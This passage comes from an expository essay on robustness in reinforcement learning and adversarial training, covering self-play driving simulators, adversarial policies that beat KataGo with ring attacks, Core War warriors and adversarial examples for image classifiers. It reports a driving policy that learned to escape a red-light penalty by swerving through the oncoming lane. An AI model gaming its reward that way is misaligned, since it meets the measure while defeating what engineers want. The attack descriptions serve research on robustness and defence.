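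Sisask and colleagues drew each car's friction coefficient from between 0.7 and 1.3 and multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy received none of these values as inputs. They then tested it in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Cars trained without the random steering and acceleration factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

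Practising a danger doesn't guarantee that a robot can survive it. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to withstand sideways pushes of 150 to 400 newtons. A trial ended if the robot tilted too far, and counted as a success if it lasted 500 steps and stayed within ten centimetres of its starting point on average. The robot succeeded in 50.3% of trials. New policies trained with pushes twice as strong succeeded in only 17.8%. Some of those pushes may have been too strong for any policy to withstand, and the reward came from an automated search that had used only the weaker pushes.

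### A four-legged robot with weak motors

In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*, You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much practice with faults helps. They trained some policies for a simulated Go1 with all 12 motors healthy and others with faults in two motors at a time. In the second group, both motors were healthy in 30% of trials, had 5 to 20% of their normal strength in 50%, and were dead in 20%. The policy had no direct information about which motors were weak. The researchers kept 22 of the 66 possible pairs of motors for testing.

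The table shows two of the several network designs tested, a standard network and one whose connections group the robot's joints by leg and body. "Upright" is the share of trials without a fall, and "speed error" is the typical difference between the commanded and actual velocity.

| Network | Training | Upright, healthy motors | Upright, weak motors | Speed error, healthy motors | Speed error, weak motors |
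|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Healthy | 100% | 69% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Standard | With faults | 100% | 88% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grouped | Healthy | 100% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Grouped | With faults | 100% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Training on faults made the robots fall less often when their motors were weak. The standard network's falls dropped from 31% of trials to 12%, and the grouped network's from 40% to 6%. But the training also made both networks worse at following commands. Even with healthy motors, the standard network's speed error was about six times as large as after training without faults. The robots may have learned a more cautious gait, much as stick insects do after losing a leg, but the study did not analyse their gaits.

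The grouped design helped with weak motors only after training on faults. When trained without faults, it fell more often than the standard network. The simulated rat's spinal circuit, by contrast, handled bumps without training on them.

The test pairs were new combinations of a familiar fault, so they don't show how the robot would cope with a broken leg or a new kind of fault. The tests also took place entirely in simulation. Earlier controllers that You and colleagues cite, trained by reinforcement learning, crossed difficult terrain or worked on real robots. Shi and colleagues could still topple one of those robots, ANYmal, with well-timed disturbances.

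### 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

The largest crash simulations are in driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single policy controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, so it practises among copies of itself (self-play). One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the paper's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, that costs less than $8,000.

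The reward has nine terms. The agents earn points for reaching goals, making progress and keeping to their lane. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing, harsh acceleration or braking, and taking time. The collision penalty is larger at high speed.

The simulator gives each agent its own random weights for these terms. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent can't observe other agents' weights, so it has to be ready for any of them. Up to 5% of agents also fail to detect other vehicles at times, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The program leaves these agents' trips out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with them but not to imitate them.

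Most driving is uneventful, and the network learns almost nothing from it. The program therefore discards every step whose advantage is smaller in magnitude than 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of the data. Like oversampling rare events, this gives surprising moments more weight, but nobody has to decide beforehand which events matter. Filtering made training more than twice as fast, and the resulting policies also seemed more robust.

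To measure reliability, the researchers set all agents to prioritize safety, reduced the random noise in their movements, and let them act more often. The agents then averaged over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For human drivers, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because its agents drove among careful copies of themselves and averaged only about 20 kilometres per hour.

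Selection played only a small part. The team used population-based training on a simplified version of the simulator to choose some of the training settings, then trained the final policy with gradients. The result is strong evidence that gradient training can produce robustness to dangers that the simulator contains. It doesn't show that gradient training is better than selection, because nobody evolved a driver with the same experience for comparison.

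A fast simulator also makes rare failures measurable. By the rule of three, a car must drive 9 million kilometres without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its incident rate is below one per 3 million kilometres. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million kilometres an hour during training, a rate that would cover that distance in 75 minutes. A single real car driving nonstop at 20 kilometres per hour would need about 50 years.

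When policies make mistakes so rarely, errors in the simulator can cause most of the remaining crashes. For example, the map files contained gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, that the simulator treated as the edge of the road. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their crashes and fixed the simulator errors, which improved both training and later test results.

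### Driving among strangers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier systems on all three. The policy had trained on altered versions of the maps in one benchmark, CARLA. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, use real maps and short scenes based on recorded traffic.

In 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the policy had 15 collisions. The researchers judged nine unavoidable because of sensor noise or faulty starting positions. In four others, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away. In the last two, another vehicle had run a red light.

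In 44,097 Waymax scenes, the policy had 187 collisions, only five of which the researchers considered avoidable and its own fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, for a total of at most about 4,400 kilometres. Counting only those five collisions, the policy crashed over 3,000 times as often per kilometre as it did among careful copies of itself. This is not a fair estimate of its crash rate on a road, because the scenes include difficult merges and turns and the other cars sometimes behaved unrealistically. But it shows that the figure of 3 million kilometres between crashes depends heavily on how the other cars drive.

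Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach in Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to eventually use it on a real car. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. The networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less practice, with 630 years of driving for one and 57 for the other. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99. The score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

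The gap came more from wrong turns and stuck cars than from crashes. The Tartu policies took a wrong turn in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%. Sometimes they stopped in the middle of a tight turn that they had room to complete, perhaps because the training map had few turns like it. The policy with fewer collisions had 15 with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across all the routes, roughly on a par with Gigaflow.

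They also broke traffic rules that their training had not properly covered. The reward had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because stop signs are treated as give-way signs in the Tartu map. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations and found that the car created a danger in 14% of them. In most of the others, it did not need to give way to anyone.

Most of the red-light violations came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. But in about 16% of the 110 that the researchers examined, the car had learned to avoid the penalty, which applied only if it crossed a line in its own lane, by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This resembles the evolved programs that exploited errors in their simulators. Both gradient training and selection can produce behavior that scores well on the engineer's measure but isn't what the engineer wants.

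### Half an hour of human driving

Agents that practise only with copies of themselves can also develop habits that don't work well around human drivers. For example, two copies may each expect the other to squeeze through a narrow gap. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, giving it about 63 years of simulated practice. It gained 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road, and was penalized for acting differently from the first network.

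The policy was tested among recorded human drivers, whose cars repeat their original movements whatever the policy does. It caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data and 1.6% for a system trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of recordings. But adding human data to self-play raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

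The car became skilful through practice and learned from the recordings which of many workable habits people use. More crashes in self-play would not have taught it this, because an odd habit doesn't cause crashes between copies that share it.

### Forgetting what a crash is like

An agent that learns to avoid crashes stops training on them, and may then lose what it learned about them. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which predict the total future reward of each possible action and learn from a memory of past experiences. As the agent improves, catastrophes become a tiny share of that memory or disappear from it, and the network's predictions about them drift, however large the penalty for a catastrophe.

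In a simple game called Adventure Seeker, a player walks left or right on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls to its death if it goes past the top. A DQN quickly learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began to walk uphill all the time and fell again.

Their remedy was a second network, a "fear model", that estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Half of its training examples always come from a separate store of moments before past catastrophes, so they can't disappear among ordinary ones. The agent then learns to predict

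target = reward now + best predicted future reward − λ × F(next state)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 games.

The fear model has to warn the agent early enough for it to avoid the catastrophe. In a pole-balancing game, a model trained to predict falls five steps ahead sometimes gave its warning when the pole was already certain to fall. Predicting 20 steps ahead worked better. Replaying the catastrophes more often, without a fear model, brought no improvement. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

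In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues penalized an agent playing Pong for each catastrophe by more than all the reward available in a game. The agent still caused catastrophes at a low but steady rate. They traced this to the same forgetting.

Populations under selection can also lose defenses against dangers they no longer meet, as island quolls lost their fear of dingoes. In a simulator, engineers can keep a danger present however good the agents become. Gigaflow's careless and impaired drivers may serve this purpose, since they keep causing emergencies that careful drivers would rarely cause.

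### Beyond the simulated range

Random variation protects a policy only against the kinds of danger that engineers put into the simulator. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's worlds have no construction zones, clusters of crashed cars or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds all three to real street maps. The resulting policy, trained without any human driving data, ranked first on the standard nuPlan test and on InterPlan, a test of rare and difficult traffic situations. *SHRED* (2026) addresses another of Gigaflow's simplifications by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians each their own way of moving.

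A program can also look for hard cases itself. *Pictura* (Yin, 2026) cites work in which a teacher program made driving policies more robust to rare events by proposing scenes that were difficult but still solvable. The scenes need to be solvable because an agent learns little from a crash it could not have avoided, just as bacteria can't adapt to a treatment that kills every cell.

If engineers discover a new danger, they can add it to the simulation and continue training. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues found that their policy generalized only partly to scenes unlike its training data, but a few minutes of further training made it nearly perfect on them. However, someone has to notice the danger first, and a car may first encounter it on a real road.

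Evidence from real roads is scarce. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and gave their policy the positions of nearby road users directly, with some noise, so it never had to recognize a cyclist in a camera image. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to real driving by training a policy on simple rendered images and then adapting it to real camera data. The policy did well on two benchmarks, but they did not test it in a car on the road.

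Plus (2026), a company that develops self-driving trucks, uses self-play to train its driving system. The trained policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety program rejects any that would lead to a collision or break other basic rules, much as Moravec's Detect-Cliff program guarded his robot. A good safety record for these trucks would therefore not show how reliable the trained policy is by itself.

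No vehicle driven by a self-play policy seems to have a published crash record. To show with 95% confidence that such a vehicle crashes less often than the average American driver, a company would need about 2.5 million kilometres of real driving without a police-reported crash.

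## Game programs trained against opponents

In a competitive game, every opponent gains from a player's weaknesses, whereas few drivers in simulated traffic are trying to make the policy crash. One might therefore expect practice against opponents to produce adversarial robustness. The best-studied case is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go.

### 95 million games against itself

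In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes in a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program then tries out moves and replies, using the network to judge the resulting positions. The number of *visits* measures how much the program searches before each move. KataGo plays both sides of its training games, so each game includes a loss for KataGo as well as a win. Gradient training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the side that won. The KataGo training site lists about 95 million such games since November 2020.

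There are good reasons to expect training against opponents to produce robustness. If one side finds a trick that works, the other side loses, and training corrects the mistake that let the trick work. Theorists have proved that idealized forms of self-play approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In Go, an opponent can only place stones or pass, so it can't distort what the program observes, as an attacker can with an image classifier.

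But both sides use the same network. If it wrongly rates some kind of position as safe, neither side is likely to attack there. Neither side then loses games because of the error, so training doesn't correct it.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network only to beat KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it on to stronger versions once it won often enough, and later let KataGo search more.

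A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

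Repeating the training against the protected KataGo produced a very different attacker. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and defend. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

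The table shows how often this attacker beat the ordinary KataGo, without the rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two results come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker's training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

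The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. The three therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can also copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

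Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's long record of wins did not reveal them, because a failure rate measured against ordinary opponents applies only to such opponents.

Large rings of stones are very rare in self-play, so KataGo's training put little weight on judging them, much as selection for escaping foxes is weak in rabbits that rarely meet one. The attacker played KataGo in every game, so it could specialize completely in beating it.

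### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program and trained new attackers against each finished defence.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence against ring attacks in December 2022. He started 0.08% of the self-play games from positions where such an attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker could no longer beat the resulting networks.

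The second defence had nine rounds. In each, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so a large ring might be hard for it to recognize. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the top human players when given enough search.

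All three defences failed against at least one new attacker.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, network of May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
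| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but the rule seldom affects a game, so self-play may have done little to train the network to use that input here. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

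The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the unprotected program. After each round, KataGo with some search could also usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, because its training data still included games from those rounds.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if engineers can find attacks with less computing power.

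### Why one attack didn't cover its variants

The first two defences trained KataGo on many examples of rings, but the new attackers mostly won with slightly different rings. One attacker made a larger, more oblong ring, and another kept only a tiny group inside its ring. Human players find these variants about equally easy to defend against.

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu explained why rings are difficult. A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players usually judge an eye by its four corners. If the opponent holds two or more of them, players consider the eye false, meaning that it doesn't protect the group. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes can keep the whole ring alive. Wu thinks the network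 applies patterns from ordinary groups to rings, where they give the wrong answer.

Rings can also differ in many ways that affect who wins. The groups inside and outside may have different numbers of empty neighbouring points, the eyes may be large or small, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Even ten such features, with three possible values each, would give 59,049 combinations. An attacker needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges. It then tends to keep using that one, so thousands of training games against it may contain little variety.

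After researchers trained ANYmal to withstand pushes from one side, it failed in a similar way when a new opponent pushed from the other. In both cases, gradient training corrected the failures it covered, but the system did not learn the general rule behind them.

People usually understand the idea behind rings in Go after a few examples. Natural selection can't have taught them this directly, since misjudging a ring has never affected how many children people had. Selection could plausibly have produced the general ability to learn from few examples, but the Go experiments don't show whether death was necessary to produce that ability.

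### KataGo since 2024

A different network design may help with rings. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games, and the mixed network lost 24%.

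Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, so the improvement may not hold against one. The original attacker also won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, but further training made it far more successful.

The convolutional network's losses suggest that self-play is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues had considered self-play a likely cause, but this network learned only from human games and still misjudged rings. Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain why both this network and the self-play programs fail.

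In the Go Magic interview, Wu said the weakness is "still unsolved" as a research problem. KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he and others added examples by hand, but some unusual combinations still defeat it. Volunteers released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody seems to have published a test of them against newly trained attackers.

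In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the 羊城晚报 newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game by keeping the position simple and protecting his lead. By contrast, the researcher who used the ring attack had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

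According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers in August 2026 that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to play stupidly, even after giving the programs nine stones. His remark fits the earlier experiments on such attacks, but it isn't a test of the newest networks.

### Training against many opponents

Training against a single opponent can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose an opponent learns to push a robot from the left. The robot learns to lean left, so the opponent switches to pushing from the right. The robot then learns to lean right, which makes it vulnerable to pushes from the left again. This cycle may repeat without the robot ever learning to withstand both pushes.

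In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated robots while a second network, the adversary, disturbed their movements. With one adversary, the resulting policies did not consistently cope with changes in the physics, and new adversaries could easily exploit them. The researchers then trained a group of adversaries from different random starting weights and picked one at random for each trial. These policies coped better, including with conditions outside the training range, and did about as well as policies trained with domain randomisation.

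The number of opponents also mattered in Czempin and Gleave's *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). In two simple games, a new attacker needed more training to beat agents that had trained against larger populations of opponents, though it could still beat them.

In 2019, DeepMind used many opponents on a much larger scale to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind built a league of agents and kept frozen copies of past ones as opponents. The main agents trained against the whole league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and did not have to be good all-round players. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

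AlphaStar's agents learned by gradient. Selection by death would have removed old agents once newer ones surpassed them, but AlphaStar's league kept them because they were still useful as opponents. An agent that trained only against the latest champions could forget how to beat an old strategy, so the league kept old agents in play, and an agent that forgot would lose games to them. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that methods of this kind could make Go programs more robust, though Wang's group expects them to need more computing power.

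### Programs that die in battle

Core War is a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share one block of memory, typically 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. If part of a warrior executes an invalid instruction, that part stops, and the warrior dies and loses when no part of it is still running. Some warriors scatter invalid instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

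Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve warriors. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals. The process works like this:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Ask the language model to write new warriors and to modify existing ones.
3. Let each candidate fight the earlier champions in the same memory, and score it.
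4. Keep the best candidate of each type, sorted by how many parallel processes it starts and how much memory it uses.
5. After many modifications, add the best warrior to the list of champions and start the next round.

The language model's own weights never change. It replaces the random mutations of ordinary evolution, which would rarely produce a working program.

Warriors score points by staying alive. A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over its duration, and the warriors alive at each moment share that moment's points equally. In a battle between two warriors, each gets 1 point if both survive. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer gets 1.5 points and the victim gets 0.5.

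Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, evolving warriors against one of 294 human-written warriors in each. Of the human warriors, 89% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96% lost to or tied with at least one. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% of the human warriors. Most evolved warriors did well against the opponent they had evolved to fight and badly against others.

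The researchers then ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors. They report 1,920 collections of candidates, which suggests about 20 rounds per run. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, and later champions could beat or tie with a larger share of them. One of the better warriors beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4%.

The runs produced cycles of three warriors, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. The total number of cycles fell by 77% when new warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. A warrior that has to beat several earlier strategies at once can't succeed by switching from one of them to another.

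Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, in that they did well and badly against the same human-written warriors, though their code did not become more alike. The trend was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by the company that ran the study with MIT, compares this convergence to that of birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

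The most successful warriors tended to start many parallel processes. An opponent has to stop all of them to kill the warrior, so damage to one matters less. Insects with more legs than they need benefit from similar redundancy.

### Death or the range of opponents?

The specialists from the single rounds failed against most new opponents. The later champions, whose lineages had faced a series of different opponents, did better. Both groups fought to the death under the same scoring rule, so selection by death alone did not make the warriors robust.

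The series of rounds seems to have mattered more than facing many opponents at once. Warriors became more general at every history length tested, even when each new one had to face only the latest champion. But the search in each round could start from all the previous champions, so some of the improvement may have come from accumulated designs and more search. The single rounds and the full runs also used different sets of human warriors for testing, so their percentages are not exactly comparable.

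Variety among the candidates also helped. When Kumar and colleagues removed losers more strictly, keeping only the best candidate at each step whatever its type, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

Death in a battle also did not remove a warrior from the population, but it lowered the warrior's average score. A warrior that died late scored better than one that died early. The program deleted a warrior only when another of the same type scored higher. A warrior could therefore die in some battles and still become champion, much as an evolved pole-balancing controller could occasionally drop its poles and still leave offspring.

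The human-written warriors in the test did not adapt to their opponents, so beating them is more like KataGo beating ordinary players than like its results against trained attackers. In the single rounds, for most human-written warriors, a dedicated search found an opponent that could beat them. The same may be true of the evolved champions.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations more directly by changing the penalty for losing. One group of warriors could evolve under the current rules, while another faced the same opponents but lost only a few points and restarted after each crash. If both groups did equally well against new attackers, the range of opponents would explain the robustness without death.

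## Image classifiers and language models trained against attack

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into categories. Unlike KataGo's opponents, someone who attacks an image classifier can alter the input itself. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker who knows the network's weights can easily find such a change by following the gradient, as training does, but changing the picture to increase the error instead of changing the weights to reduce it.

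### One step of attack and defence

Adversarial training applies the worst-case objective to each training image:

minimize over w: the average over images of [the maximum over allowed d of L(w, x + d, y)]

Here w stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, d for a change to the image and L for the error. Usually d may alter each colour value by no more than a fixed amount.

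Adversarial training uses the worst-case change to each image but still averages the loss over all images, so a kind of image that makes up one example in 100,000 gets little more weight than in ordinary training.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show one round of attack and training. Suppose its weights are 1 and 2, and it answers "goat" if the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. A picture of a goat with inputs 0.5 and 0.1 scores

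1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7

An attacker may change each input by up to 0.3. Both weights are positive, so the most harmful change lowers both inputs by 0.3:

1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.2) = −0.2

The classifier now misses the goat. If the error for a goat picture is the negative of its score, a gradient step of size 0.5 adds half of each changed input to its weight. The weights become 1.1 and 1.9, and the attacked picture's score rises to −0.16. After six steps the weights are 1.6 and 1.4, and the attacked picture scores 0.04, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier has learned to rely more on the first input, whose sign the attacker can't flip. Ordinary training on the unchanged picture would have raised both weights.

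With the new weights, the classifier gets another goat picture wrong even though nobody has attacked it. The picture's inputs are −0.2 and 0.15, and its score fell from 0.1 under the original weights to −0.11.

### Why random noise misses these changes

A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny chosen change, because an image contains many values that can all be changed at once. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, has 3,072 colour values per image. Suppose a linear classifier gives each value a weight of 1. An attacker who lowers every value by 0.01 lowers the score by about 31. If each value goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.55. Random noise would have to be about 55 times as large to have the same effect.

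Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared attacks with random changes on networks that told two CIFAR-10 categories apart. For a typical pair of categories, attacks succeeded on 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. When the changes were up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack found, at least one fooled the network on only 0.17% of the images. The figure rose to 2.6% at up to five times the size and 41% at up to ten times. A network for larger photos resisted random changes even better. Attacks succeeded on 94% of its images, but random changes up to ten times as large fooled it on only 2.5% of those.

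They also proved that, for a picture near a straight decision boundary, the chance of finding a harmful change at random shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Training on noisy images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and greatly lowered their ordinary accuracy.

A long record of surviving random accidents is therefore weak evidence of robustness to disturbances that an opponent chooses. This applies to animals as well as networks, since rockfalls aren't aimed at the weakest point in a goat's reflexes.

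### Robust accuracy and its cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On its main CIFAR-10 list, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of ordinary images correctly and none of the attacked ones. A 2018 version of adversarial training reached 44.04% robust accuracy. As of April 2026, the leading network reached 73.71% and classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly.

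These scores are upper limits, because a better attack may find changes that the standard set of attacks misses. One defence scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Four published defences on the list score less than 1.5%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report the leading network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and predicted that this approach would level off near 90% robust accuracy, however much computing power engineers used. By their calculation, matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available, though more efficient methods could change that estimate.

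Part of the remaining error comes from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. Three raters from the same team are a small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. Still, the network failed on many images that people could recognize.

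Defenses against attack also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended networks from RobustBench with undefended ones. Among pairs with exactly the same network design, the defended networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 categories, and 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has small photos in 100 categories. In 184 comparisons, including some between networks with only similar designs, just two defended networks were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

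The best networks lose less ordinary performance, partly because they train on far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network used 300 million synthetic images. Selection involves a similar trade-off when a defence such as the goats' thick coat means fewer offspring in ordinary years, but an engineer can decide how much ordinary performance to give up.

### Changes outside the allowed set

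Training against one set of changes can make a network more vulnerable to others. In the two-input example, the training covered only changes of up to 0.3 per input. Suppose an attacker lowers the first input by 0.6 and leaves the second alone. The original classifier still recognizes the goat, with a score of 0.1, but the adversarially trained one misses it, with a score of −0.02, because it relies more on the first input.

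Engineers can rarely list every change a network will meet. In a large study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), researchers trained networks against image changes with a limit on each colour value, then tested them on attacks with a limit on the total change and on ordinary damage such as snow, blur and heavy compression. Robustness across all the tests depended strongly on the network's design and earlier training. Convolutional networks that had first learned from large labelled collections often did best, although newer designs are more popular.

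*Auto-ART* (2026) applies a similar range of tests to ten networks from RobustBench, and argues that measuring changes in only one way hides some of their worst failures. A network's leaderboard rank is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will perform under a new kind of disturbance.

### Image networks designed by evolution

Evolutionary search can also design image classifiers. A program mutates the layout of a network, such as the number and type of its layers, trains each variant by gradient descent and keeps the most accurate. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2022) tested six undefended networks against attack, five designed this way and one designed by hand.

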